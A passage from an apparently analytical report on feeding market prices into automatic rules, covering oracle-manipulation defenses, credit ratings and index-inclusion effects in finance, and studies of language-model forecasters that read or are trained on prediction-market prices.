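Both methods may fail together in a panic. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that sharp price swings make manipulation more profitable and congest the blockchain, which delays the oracle's updates. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument is a good reason not to judge an oracle by its average error on calm days.

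The third defense is to limit the amount that depends on a price to what the market behind it can absorb. A lending program could value collateral at what it would raise if sold all at once. In the $4 example, the pool would pay $16,667 for the 25,000 tokens, so the program would lend $8,333, which is less than the borrower spent pushing up the price. Mango allowed a much larger position than such a rule would have. Eisenberg's position equaled at least 125 days of MNGO trading on one of the three exchanges, where daily volume was at most 3.2 million tokens in the days before the attack.

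A ceiling on total lending also limits the damage when the price is wrong for some other reason. Lenders against msUSD had already lent out nearly all their money when its price fell, so there was little left to take. I think depth limits are the most promising of the three defenses because they don't require the program to work out which price is true, though they are supported more by arithmetic than by tests.

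The depth rule reduces how much honest users can borrow. An owner of 20,000 tokens who could borrow $10,000 at the quoted price could borrow only $3,333 under the rule. The limit would be even lower for event contracts in thin markets. Pushing the made-up port contract to 80 cents cost about $44 on average, so a program that let no more than $44 depend on the price could use it for almost no decisions.

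## Credit ratings and stock indexes as inputs to fixed rules

Regulators and investors used outside numbers in fixed rules long before prediction markets supplied any. A bond's credit rating can determine how much capital an insurer must hold against it, and a stock index determines which shares an index fund buys. A rating is an agency's opinion and an index is a weighted list of companies, so neither is a market-implied probability. But because both have driven automatic decisions for decades, researchers have measured effects that are still mostly hypothetical for event contracts.

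### How ratings got into the rules

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The three biggest agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually paid for the rating.

In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating agencies' manuals to identify which bonds were speculative. In 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings, so it began approving agencies to establish whose ratings counted. Other regulations now use the approved agencies' ratings, as do private contracts such as loan agreements, according to the Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical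 Rating Organization Standard*.

Capital rules set how much of its own money a firm must have to absorb losses. Until 2021, an American life insurer needed $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds in the BBB range and $4.60 in the BB range just below. If an agency downgraded a $10 million holding from BBB− to BB+, the requirement rose from $130,000 to $460,000, even if the company's chance of default had barely changed. Investment mandates can be stricter. If a pension fund allows its manager to hold only investment-grade bonds, the manager must sell after the same one-notch downgrade. Loan contracts often require collateral or a higher interest rate after a downgrade.

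These rules save everyone the work of studying each borrower. They also make many investors react to the same notch at the same time.

### What official approval was worth

Healthier companies get better credit ratings and would pay less to borrow anyway, so the link between ratings and borrowing costs doesn't by itself show that the rules matter. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) separates the effect of the rules from that of company health by using a regulatory change. In February 2003, the SEC approved a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, for use in rules on bond investment. DBRS was already rating companies, but regulated investors could now count its ratings under those rules.

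After the approval, bond yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. For each notch that DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, the company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points, or about $1.95 million a year on $500 million of bonds. The effect came from cases where DBRS was the more generous agency, and it was larger near the investment-grade line. If approval had made investors trust DBRS more, its harsher ratings should also have affected yields. The pattern fits much better with investors using DBRS ratings to meet rules about which bonds they could hold.

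For several years before September 2017, DBRS was the only one of the four rating agencies approved by the European Central Bank that still rated Portugal investment grade. That rating alone kept Portuguese government bonds eligible for the ECB's lending and purchase programs.

The 0.39-point change also distorts default probabilities calculated from bond yields. With the 60% loss assumed in the earlier bond example, a 0.39-point fall in yield implies an annual default probability that is 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65 points lower. Software making this calculation in 2003 would have reported that some companies had become safer, when only the SEC's list had changed.

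### Inflated ratings

When a better rating saves a company almost $2 million a year, the company has a good reason to look for a generous agency. Moody's seems to have lowered its standards after the SEC's 1975 rule made approved ratings more valuable. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard found that companies Moody's first rated after the rule ran into trouble more often than companies given the same rating before it.

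Ratings inflation was worst for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The arranger of a CDO pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first and usually has an AAA rating. Investors accept a low interest rate on AAA debt, so the arranger earns more if the AAA tranche is bigger. In a $1 billion pool, raising that tranche from 65% to 75% moves $100 million of riskier debt into the AAA tranche without changing the underlying loans.

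Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the size of the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the size that a leading rating agency's main model supported. The agency often made adjustments outside the model that enlarged the AAA tranche, and these grew over time. The adjustments were largest for CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA tranche. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, one grade lower.

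An agency is entitled to overrule its model, which may miss something an analyst knows. But CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the analysts had been adding real information, the adjusted CDOs should have held up about as well as others with the same rating. Griffin and Tang couldn't observe why analysts made each adjustment, so the data don't show whether an agency wanted to please its customers or was honestly too optimistic.

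Arrangers could exploit a rating without any help from the agency. A single grade covers debts of varying quality, and the riskier debts within it pay more interest, so an arranger with a target rating has reason to fill the pool with the riskier ones. Asset-backed securities that went into CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of similar securities that had the same initial rating but stayed out. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law, which would also apply to a rule that treated every contract trading between 5 and 10 cents as equally risky.

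### Forced sales

Insurers own more than a third of America's investment-grade corporate bonds. When a bond drops to junk, the capital rule gives every insurer holding it a reason to sell in the same few weeks. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, used records of insurers' transactions to test whether they do.

The insurers with the least room under the capital rules were the most likely to sell downgraded bonds. Bonds likely to face this selling fell in price and then recovered. The recovery suggests forced selling, for the same reason that reversals suggested manipulation in Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. If a bond falls from $95 to $85 after a downgrade and is back at $90 a few months later, then probably about $5 of the drop reflected news and the other $5 was the discount insurers accepted to sell quickly.

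The effect was larger when the insurance industry was in poor shape, so that many insurers needed to sell at the same time. However, a 2009 draft of the paper, based on trades from 2001 to 2005, reported that many bonds did not show a strong effect. A rating rule therefore seems to cause a fire sale only when it binds enough holders and too few other investors have money ready to buy. The same was true of the ten lenders in the credit example.

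### AIG's collateral calls

A subsidiary of the insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a debt defaults, on about $78 billion of CDOs backed largely by mortgages. Most of the CDO tranches had AAA ratings when it sold the swaps. Many of the swaps required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the CDO's market value fell, or if a rating agency downgraded either the CDO or AIG itself.

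The first disputes were about prices. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion, based on its own estimate of what the CDOs were worth. Hardly anyone was trading them, so AIG could argue that the estimate was too low, and in August it paid $450 million while the two sides kept negotiating. An automatic program would have paid the full amount. But CDO values kept falling, so Goldman's low estimate was a better predictor of later values than AIG's.

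The ratings trigger was harder to dispute. On September 15, 2008, all three big rating agencies cut AIG by two or three notches, partly because it was running short of cash. The downgrade worsened the shortage. AIG estimated that it would need more than $20 billion at short notice to cover extra collateral and contracts that counterparties could now end. It didn't have the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

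A fund financed mainly by the Federal Reserve later bought many of these CDOs for roughly half their face value. It had sold them by 2012, earning the public about $6.6 billion. The late-2008 prices were therefore probably below the CDOs' long-run value, partly because investors demanded a large risk premium.

### The retreat from ratings

After the crisis, Congress ordered federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness, under Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, published similar principles. It asked authorities to remove or replace references to ratings where they had suitable alternatives, and banks and large investors to make their own credit judgments instead of relying on ratings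 mechanically.

Credit ratings were hard to replace. American bank regulators settled on a crude rule that requires about the same capital for all ordinary corporate loans. A bank can no longer gain from an inflated rating, but it has a reason to prefer lending to a shaky company over a very safe one, because the shaky company pays more interest and the loan needs no more capital. Removing ratings did not solve the problem of borrowers and banks choosing the riskiest assets within a category.

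Insurance regulators replaced credit ratings with loss estimates from outside firms when setting capital requirements for mortgage securities, and based the requirements on each insurer's own exposure as well. Hanley and Nikolova (2020), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that insurers afterward became less likely to sell poorly rated mortgage securities. That should mean fewer forced sales, but the regulators still relied on outside estimates, which can also be wrong.

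In 2023 the SEC removed credit ratings from an exemption in its trading rules for new bond issues. The exemption now depends on whether the issuer's chance of default over the next year, as estimated by a model, is below 0.055%. Such estimates are usually based on the company's debts and the level and volatility of its share price, so the SEC has replaced a rating with a probability that is partly market-implied.

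As of 2026, regulators have only partly stopped relying on credit ratings. The international Basel rules for banks let countries keep using ratings as long as banks also do their own checks, and many countries still use them. American insurers still use agency ratings for most of their corporate bonds, although since January 2026 the regulators' own analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their view by three notches or more. That power came 15 years after Dodd-Frank, which suggests that ratings are hard to remove once thousands of contracts and capital calculations use them.

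### Replacing ratings with credit default swap prices

*Credit Default Swap Spreads as Viable Substitutes for Credit Ratings* (Flannery, Houston and Partnoy, 2010) proposed using these market prices where rules had used ratings. The buyer of a credit default swap pays an annual fee, called the spread, for insurance against a borrower's default. A spread of 3% on $10 million of debt costs $300,000 a year, and a higher spread means that traders see more risk.

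Flannery and colleagues studied credit default swap spreads for 15 large financial institutions from 2006 through 2009. Spreads took in new information about as quickly as share prices did, and much more quickly than ratings. From the summer of 2007 at the latest, spreads reacted promptly to bad news about the institutions, but they had not reflected the risks building before then. A capital rule based on spreads would have required no extra capital during the boom, and more once the crisis had started, when it was hardest to raise.

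The blog post *Credit Rating Alternatives* (2010) objected that all 15 institutions had highly liquid credit default swaps. Most rated borrowers are far smaller, and many have no swaps at all, so a regulator would have to use thinly traded prices for them or have no prices. The face value of the swap market also fell from about $60 trillion at the end of 2007 to under $10 trillion ten years later, partly because dealers canceled offsetting contracts. A regulator applying a rule written for the 2007 market would have had fewer usable prices in 2017.

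Another post on the same blog, *Credit Ratings vs. Credit Default Swaps* (2010), argued that prices already depend on ratings. It cited Vink and Fabozzi's finding that ratings were a major factor in how newly issued securitized debt was priced. Kisgen and Strahan's result supports this objection, since yields moved when an existing rating gained official status. A regulator who compares how well ratings and spreads predict trouble therefore doesn't learn how spreads would behave if nobody used ratings.

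Spreads on a big bank also reflect the chance of a government rescue, which creates the same problem that Bond and colleagues found in share prices.

One compromise is to convert spreads into ratings. Chicago Booth's *Is There a Better Way to Spot Risky Investments?* describes research that uses swap spreads to build a market-based rating system, on the grounds that trading continuously reveals information about each firm. Grades would absorb small daily changes in the spread, but they would also bring back sharp cutoffs between ratings. A manipulator would only need to push the spread across the nearest cutoff, and everyone bound by the rule would still react at the same time.

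### Why joining an index forces purchases

An index fund promises investors the return on an index, so it has to own the companies in the index regardless of what its managers think of them. When a company joins the S&P 500, funds that track the index must buy its shares at roughly the same time and at almost any price. For researchers, this resembles an experiment in which someone buys a large number of shares without having any news about the company.

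The comparison is imperfect because investors might take an addition to an S&P index as praise for the company. A committee chooses which eligible company to add, and candidates have to pass a profit test. However, S&P says in its documentation that it adds stocks to keep the index representative, not because of the company's fundamentals.

Two 1986 studies found that shares rose by about 3% around the announcement that they would join the S&P 500. Andrei Shleifer found that the gain lasted at least ten trading days and was larger when index funds bought more. It was unrelated to the quality of the company's bonds, which makes it less likely that investors were treating inclusion as an endorsement of the company. Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel found a similar jump, but in their data it almost completely reversed within two weeks. In both studies, purchases without news moved the prices of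 some of the most heavily traded shares in the world.

Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that the effect grew at first and then almost vanished, although the enormous growth of index funds should have increased it. The table shows the average return from just before the announcement to just after the change took effect, minus the return on the index.

| Period | Companies added | Companies removed |
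|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.4% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | 1.0% | −0.6% |

The figure in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the same decades, index-tracking funds went from buying almost none of a new member's stock to buying more than 6% of it.

### How the market learned to absorb the purchases

Greenwood and Sammon treat the price change as *M* × *D*, where *D* is the share of the company that index funds have to buy and *M* is how much the price changes for each percentage point they buy. Either a smaller *D* or a smaller *M* could explain the decline.

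Part of the answer is that *D* is smaller than it looks. More than 70% of recent additions to the S&P 500 came from S&P's index of medium-sized companies. Funds tracking that index have to sell these stocks just as S&P 500 funds buy them, so much of the demand cancels out. In the 2010s, companies that moved up from the medium-sized index lost 1.8% on average, while those that joined from outside gained 5.4%.

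Changes in the types of company joining explained only about one percentage point of the decline. Greenwood and Sammon conclude that earlier buying by traders who anticipated additions, which would move the price before the announcement, played only a limited role. Shares rose by 18.7% in the 100 trading days before an addition in the 2010s, compared with 9.6% in the 1990s. But S&P adds companies that have grown, so this rise doesn't prove that traders anticipated the additions. Returns in the last 20 days before the announcement, when early buying should be most visible, hardly changed.

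Most of the decline came from *M*, which fell by a factor of about 20 even after allowing for the offsetting sales. General trading costs also fell, but too little and too early to explain the decline. Banks set up teams that specialize in index changes, and trading volume became more concentrated around the dates when the changes take effect. Total institutional ownership of a company barely changes when it joins the index, so index funds are mostly buying from other institutions, which now stand ready to sell to them.

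Tesla was an exception. When it joined in 2020, it was the largest addition ever relative to the index's size, and its shares outperformed the index by about 53% between the announcement and the change. Excluding Tesla, the average effect in 2020 was −0.03%. Tesla's gap between announcement and change was 32 days instead of the usual week or so, which left more time for other good news to raise the price. Even so, its case suggests that the market's ability to absorb forced purchases has limits.

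### The rush to add new giants in 2026

Index providers changed their entry rules in 2026, when several very large private companies were preparing to go public. Nasdaq (2026) proposed adding a newly listed company to the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if its market value ranked among the top 40 members. *Letter Type B*, a form letter opposing the plan, says the previous wait was three months and argues that new shares need that time for trading to establish a reasonable price.

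Nasdaq adopted the fast entry rule, effective May 1. Nasdaq said fund managers mostly supported it. Several individual investors sent nearly identical objections that it could direct index fund money into overvalued companies.

The other change concerns free float, the shares that are actually available to trade. The old rule excluded companies with less than 10% free float and gave every other company its full weight. The new rule has no minimum, but it counts no more than three times the value of the free float. Nasdaq first proposed five times. For a company whose listed shares are worth $1 trillion, the value that counts toward its weight is:

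| Free float | Old rule | First proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Excluded | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| 20% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $600 billion |
| 40% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The new rule is stricter for companies with a moderately small float and looser for those with a very small float. If index funds own 2% of the index, they would have to buy $3 billion of the company with a 5% float, or 6% of its tradable shares. The rule is a modest version of the depth limit proposed earlier for lending programs, since it ties the size of an automatic purchase to how much the market can supply.

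SpaceX was the first big test. It began trading on June 12, rose by about 50% in three days and then lost nearly all of the gain. It joined the Nasdaq-100 on July 7, and its shares fell almost 6% early that day, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026). Index buying may still have affected the price, because traders knew the date in advance and some may have bought earlier to sell to the funds.

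The AI company Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, about a month after its first day of trading. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that more than $800 billion tracks the index. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects the funds to buy over $12 billion of the shares, about twice the $6 billion in Inquisitr's report. Either amount is less than 1% of the company's $1.58 trillion market value, though it would be a larger part of the tradable shares.

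MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had gained nearly 50% from their lowest close by the time Nasdaq announced the company's addition to the index. Traders could have worked out from the published rule that Anthropic would qualify, so some of that gain may reflect expected buying by index funds. A program that treated the share price purely as a judgment of Anthropic's prospects would mistake any such gain for an improvement in those prospects.

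In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected similar changes to the S&P 500. It kept its 12-month wait after an initial public offering, its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be tradable, and its test of positive earnings in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, so its size alone won't qualify it for the index. S&P did loosen the tradable-share requirement for its broad-market indexes, which aim to cover nearly every company. The two providers' rules in effect allow a comparison between fast and slow entry, but two fast entries are too few to draw conclusions.

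### A slow opinion and a fast price

A rating differs from a market price in who can distort it. Inflating a CDO's rating required the cooperation of the rating agency, which had an incentive to satisfy the customer who paid it. An exchange such as Kalshi earns fees whichever way a price moves, so it has no similar reason to favor one side. But anyone with $345 could push the hypothetical port contract to 80 cents without the exchange's cooperation. The history of ratings is therefore weak evidence about how often people will manipulate prices, or who will do it.

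Rating errors can also last longer than price errors. Nobody could trade against an AAA rating to correct it, and the inflated CDO ratings stood for years, while Iowa's traders reversed most false prices within hours. This comparison favors prices in busy markets but is less reassuring about quiet ones, like most of those on Manifold.

Speed is a disadvantage, however, when a rule forces sales. An agency might downgrade a company once in several years, whereas a price moving between 45 and 55 cents can cross a 50-cent threshold several times in a day. Insurers whose capital requirements followed such a price might have to sell and buy back the same bond within a week. Slow ratings limit how often a rule forces sales, which is probably one reason investors have tolerated them for so long.

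Kisgen and Strahan's finding applies best to market-implied probabilities because it doesn't depend on how the number is produced. DBRS's ratings became more valuable when a rule began to count them, even though the rated companies hadn't changed. A contract price would gain value in the same way if a lender or regulator used it. The evidence on forced bond sales also applies, because those sales happened when many holders shared one threshold, and replacing ratings with prices would leave that threshold in place.

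The evidence from stock indexes is the most encouraging, but it depends on conditions that event contracts may not meet. Traders learned to absorb index purchases because they knew when the funds would buy, other investors already owned shares they could sell, and the purchases didn't change the company's earnings. Even under those conditions, learning took decades. Traders get no such notice when a lender keeps its rule private. Publishing the threshold would help them prepare, but it would also let a manipulator see how far to push the price. And a credit cut, unlike an index purchase, changes the company's prospects.

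## Tests of AI models that read market prices or are trained on them

Unlike an insurer's capital rule, which applies a credit rating without checking it, a language model can in principle check a market price against the news. Developers can put the price in the model's prompt as one more fact, or train the model to give answers close to the price. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with real prices from fairly busy markets.

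### When copying the price would have worked better

ForecastBench (2025) compares forecasts by language models and people. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many entrants see the market price along with the question. In the first published results, the best language model overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the price in its prompt. It had a Brier score of 0.107 on 76 market questions (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.074.

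Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that the market price alone scored 0.096 on those questions. They give the best model's score as 0.109, which differs slightly from the benchmark's own figure. By either figure, the model would have scored better by repeating the market price it was given in its prompt.

Their own system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, did improve on the price. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, and each produces a forecast. A supervising model then looks up the points they disagree on. A final correction moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. The table shows how search and the price affected the score on the same kind of market questions.

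| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, no model | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

When a model that couldn't search adjusted the market price, the result was less accurate than the price itself. The model had no recent information to add, so most of its changes were probably noise. The model with search did have information to add, and the price still improved its forecasts a little. With only 76 questions, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

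*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) made a similar comparison across all of ForecastBench, using more than 400,000 forecasts on settled market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. The two that came closest to beating the market were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

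The benchmark scores forecasters against the market price on the day their forecasts are due, but the price in the prompt is ten days older. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077 (lower is better), so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would also have scored worse than the market. Dominus is therefore not quite right to say that the 442 lost to the price they were shown. Dominus also makes a fairer comparison, finding that 204 of 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

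ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without it. The typical Brier score (lower is better), converted from the benchmark's index, was about 0.235 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and about 0.10 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085.

These models clearly used the market price, but they also adjusted it in their forecasts without good reason. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%.

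### Revising a price in the light of text

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better instructions would help. Kalshi lists contracts on whether a company will say a particular word in its next earnings call with investors. For 856 of these contracts, the researchers took the price from a week before the call and gave the model GPT-5.1 the transcript of the company's previous call and recent news. One of the researchers works at Kalshi.

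| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with text only | 0.199 |
| Model with text and price, no special instructions | 0.167 |
| Model told to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point removed most of the loss in accuracy, but the revised forecast was still worse than the price. Only the blend scored better than the price, and its gain of 0.001 is too small to rely on. In one place the paper gives the price's score as 0.144 instead of 0.140, a discrepancy four times as large as the gain.

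The model and the market favored different outcomes in 70 cases, and the market had the smaller error in 42 of them. The model did better in 22 of 38 cases when the price was between 50 and 70 cents, but in only one of 14 when it was above 70 cents. A developer might therefore let a model revise prices between 50 and 70 cents but not higher ones, although a rule based on so few cases needs testing on new cases.

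It may seem odd that blending the price with a worse forecast can improve it. If the price has weight *w*, the Brier score of the blend is exactly

*w* × (price's score) + (1 − *w*) × (model's score) − *w* × (1 − *w*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The last term is the benefit of disagreement. When one forecast is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel. The blend beats the price if the model's score is worse by less than *w* × *D*. In the earnings-call test, the scores imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 12 points, so *D* was about 0.0145 and *w* × *D* about 0.010. The model's score was worse by 0.007, which was just close enough. A model that copies the price has a *D* of zero and adds nothing.

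Alur and colleagues found a larger benefit from blending the market price with their system's forecast in 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five dates. The price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a blend with about two thirds of its weight on the price improved on both, scoring 0.106. They call these markets liquid, though the minimum was only 5,000 contracts traded over a market's life. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, adding the price to the system's forecast didn't help. That forecast seems to have used the price already, since its score of 0.075 matches that of the system version given the price.

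None of these studies gave a model a deliberately false price, but the blending formula shows how much one would change the final forecast. If someone pushes a contract from 50 to 80 cents and the model's own estimate stays at 50%, a blend that gives the price 70% of the weight rises from 50% to 71%. A model told to start from the price would probably raise its own estimate too, which would push the blend above 71%.

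If a model has no access to the market price, a gap of, say, 30 points between its forecast and the price is a warning that something needs checking. Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites when they wanted forecasts made without the price. A gap can also appear because traders know something the model didn't find, so a person or a second search would have to work out which forecast was wrong.

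### Training a model to match Polymarket

In the Oxford master's-level thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small language models to predict the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest yes-or-no markets, taking those prices "as the ground truth".

The argument for training a model on market prices instead of outcomes is that a price close to the true probability avoids the luck in a single outcome. For example, the right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a single roll only gives a yes or a no. If the die lands on six, a model that said 100% scores better than one that said 17%. The correct forecast scores better over thousands of rolls, but a few hundred unrelated events may not be enough to average out the luck.

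Levy trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each model received a question, its settlement rules and a short news summary written by another AI system, but not the market price. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, software scored them, and training made answers like the better-scoring ones more likely.

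For a market price *p* and a forecast *q*, the score was

*p* × ln *q* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*),

known as negative cross-entropy. Higher is better, and the best possible forecast is *q* = *p*. Levy capped the penalty at −5 per question.

### An arithmetic test of noisy labels

Before using real markets, Levy tested the argument on school arithmetic. The questions came from a standard set of word problems, restricted to those with answers from 25 to 75. Levy then trained the smallest Qwen model in three ways:

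- In the regular version, the model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer.
- In the randomized version, the correct answer served as a percentage chance. A problem whose answer was 30 had the label 100 with probability 30% and the label 0 otherwise.
- In the format-only version, the model earned a reward for presenting its answer properly, whether or not it was right.

The randomized version simulates training on event outcomes, and the regular version simulates training on true probabilities. After 512 examples, the regular model answered about 75% of problems correctly, the format-only model 67.5%, and the randomized model about 65% on average over several runs. Levy concluded that noisy labels were usually worse than no useful labels, and that true probabilities were about four standard deviations better.

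The second conclusion is much better supported than the first. The randomized result varied by 2.5 percentage points between runs, as much as it fell short of the format-only model.

The test also leaves out the most important difference between a price and a probability, which is that market prices contain risk premiums, fees and mistakes. The regular model learned from exactly correct answers. A fourth version, trained on labels that were steady but a few points wrong, would have imitated training on prices more closely.

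In a note added to the thesis on October 25, 2026, Levy acknowledged another weakness. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's advantage by how much the scores vary within its group. Bereket and Leskovec later found that removing this step improves calibration, and Levy regrets not removing it in the outcome-based experiments.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model has given two answers, 70% and 90%. The squared error of the 90% answer is smaller by 0.08 if the event happens, and that of the 70% answer is smaller by 0.32 if it doesn't. The 70% answer is therefore better on average, because 0.3 × 0.32 is more than 0.7 × 0.08. But dividing by the variation within each group gives both differences the same weight. Training then favors the 90% answer, which has the smaller error 70% of the time, and the model becomes overconfident.

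When the label is a market price of 70%, the 70% answer always scores best, with or without the division. The flaw therefore put outcome labels at a disadvantage and had almost no effect on price labels. Levy says the flaw weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

The flawed formula also affected the one attempt to train on real outcomes. Levy used settled questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let the models consult old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. This experiment also used different questions and a different source of information from the Polymarket one, so comparing their results isn't a fair test of the two kinds of label.

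### Results, and the problem of scoring against the price

Training on Polymarket prices brought every model's outputs much closer to those prices. Levy ran each model size twice and compared the results with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no such training.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
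| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | — |

A model that always predicts 50% scores −0.69 on this measure, whatever the prices are. The untrained Qwen models scored worse, probably because they gave extreme answers that lost up to five points each. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to avoid badly wrong answers. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than a model that always predicts 50%.

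The trained models all stopped improving at about the same level, regardless of size. Levy attributes this to the limited information in the news summaries, which may be right. But even a model that copied the prices perfectly would score below zero. If every contract traded at 9 cents, for example, a model that predicted 9% every time would score −0.30. Levy doesn't report what a perfect copier would have scored on these markets, so it is hard to tell how much further the trained models could have improved.

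When the models received longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did. The small models' advantage seems to depend on the summaries being short.

The larger problem is that the scores measure closeness to the market price, which is also what the training rewarded. The small models hadn't seen the test questions, so they hadn't memorized the answers, but unlike Claude, they had been trained to predict Polymarket's prices. Such a test rewards a model for copying the market's errors. In the earlier example of 8-cent contracts that pay out 5% of the time, a model would score better by answering 8% than 5%. The small models beat Claude at predicting Polymarket's prices, but the test doesn't show whether they forecast events better.

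Alur and colleagues used the same shortcut in one test, scoring forecasts for 1,750 open markets against their prices because the outcomes weren't known. They warned that even a perfect forecaster wouldn't score zero that way. They also checked their system on 64 markets that had closed. It scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, a difference too small to distinguish from luck with so few markets.

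Levy's later note also covers leakage, where a model accidentally receives the answer. Among 1,024 news summaries, one contained the exact Polymarket price and seven contained figures close to it. Four of those eight belonged to the experiment in the table. Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4 / 512, or 0.039. The test set was only the last 128 questions, so if all four were in it, the limit would be 0.156. That is still smaller than the gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude, which received the same summaries, so leakage doesn't explain the result.

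Another ten summaries contained old prices that differed substantially from the current ones. A developer who wants a forecast independent of the market would have to remove prices from the news as well as from the prompt.

### Mixing prices with outcomes

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model trained only on prices will struggle to outperform the market. They recommend using both prices and outcomes, and giving less weight to prices from markets with few participants.

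They argue that whether prices or outcomes make better training labels depends on how many similar events the training data contain. Suppose some type of event happens 30% of the time, and its price is always five points too high. A single outcome is typically 46 points away from 30%, so the price is a much better label. Collecting more examples doesn't reduce the error in the price, but it does average out the luck in the outcomes. After about 84 events, the average outcome is typically closer to 30% than the price is. Prices are therefore better labels for rare events such as presidential elections, and outcomes are better for common ones such as monthly economic figures.

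Lee and colleagues describe several ways to train a model on both outcomes and market prices. The developer can reward accurate forecasts of the outcome and add a penalty for straying from the price, with a smaller penalty in thinly traded markets. Earlier work by Halawi and colleagues accepted any answer within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, answers from 60% to 75% counted as correct. A price recorded partway between the question and the outcome can also be a good label, because it reflects later news but is still a probability. Lee and colleagues support their proposals with a simple simulation, but they don't train a language model to compare them.

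Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a blend of market-implied probabilities and a model's forecasts of whether announced takeovers will go through. Takeovers usually have no event contract, so they calculated the implied probability from the share price of the company being bought. If the offer is $50 a share, the shares now trade at $46, and they would fall to $30 without a deal, the implied probability is (46 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 80%. The result depends heavily on the $30 figure, which is a guess. If the shares would fall only to $38, the same market price implies 67%.

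On the day a deal is announced, the training label gives 30% weight to the market-implied probability and 70% to the outcome. The market's weight shrinks to zero as the deal nears its end. If the market-implied chance of a bad outcome is 20% on the first day and the deal falls through, that day's label for a bad outcome is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 1 = 76%. If the deal closes, the label is 6%. This trains the model on the outcome without teaching it that it should have been certain on the first day.

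On 404 later deals, the trained model scored 0.151 and the market-implied probability 0.199 after a statistical correction. Without prices in the labels, the model's score worsened to 0.181. This is the best evidence that prices can help in training, but the researchers compared the blended labels only with plain outcomes. Blending outcomes with a fixed figure, such as the usual share of deals that fail, would also have discouraged overconfidence, so some of the gain may have come from softer labels rather than from information in the prices.

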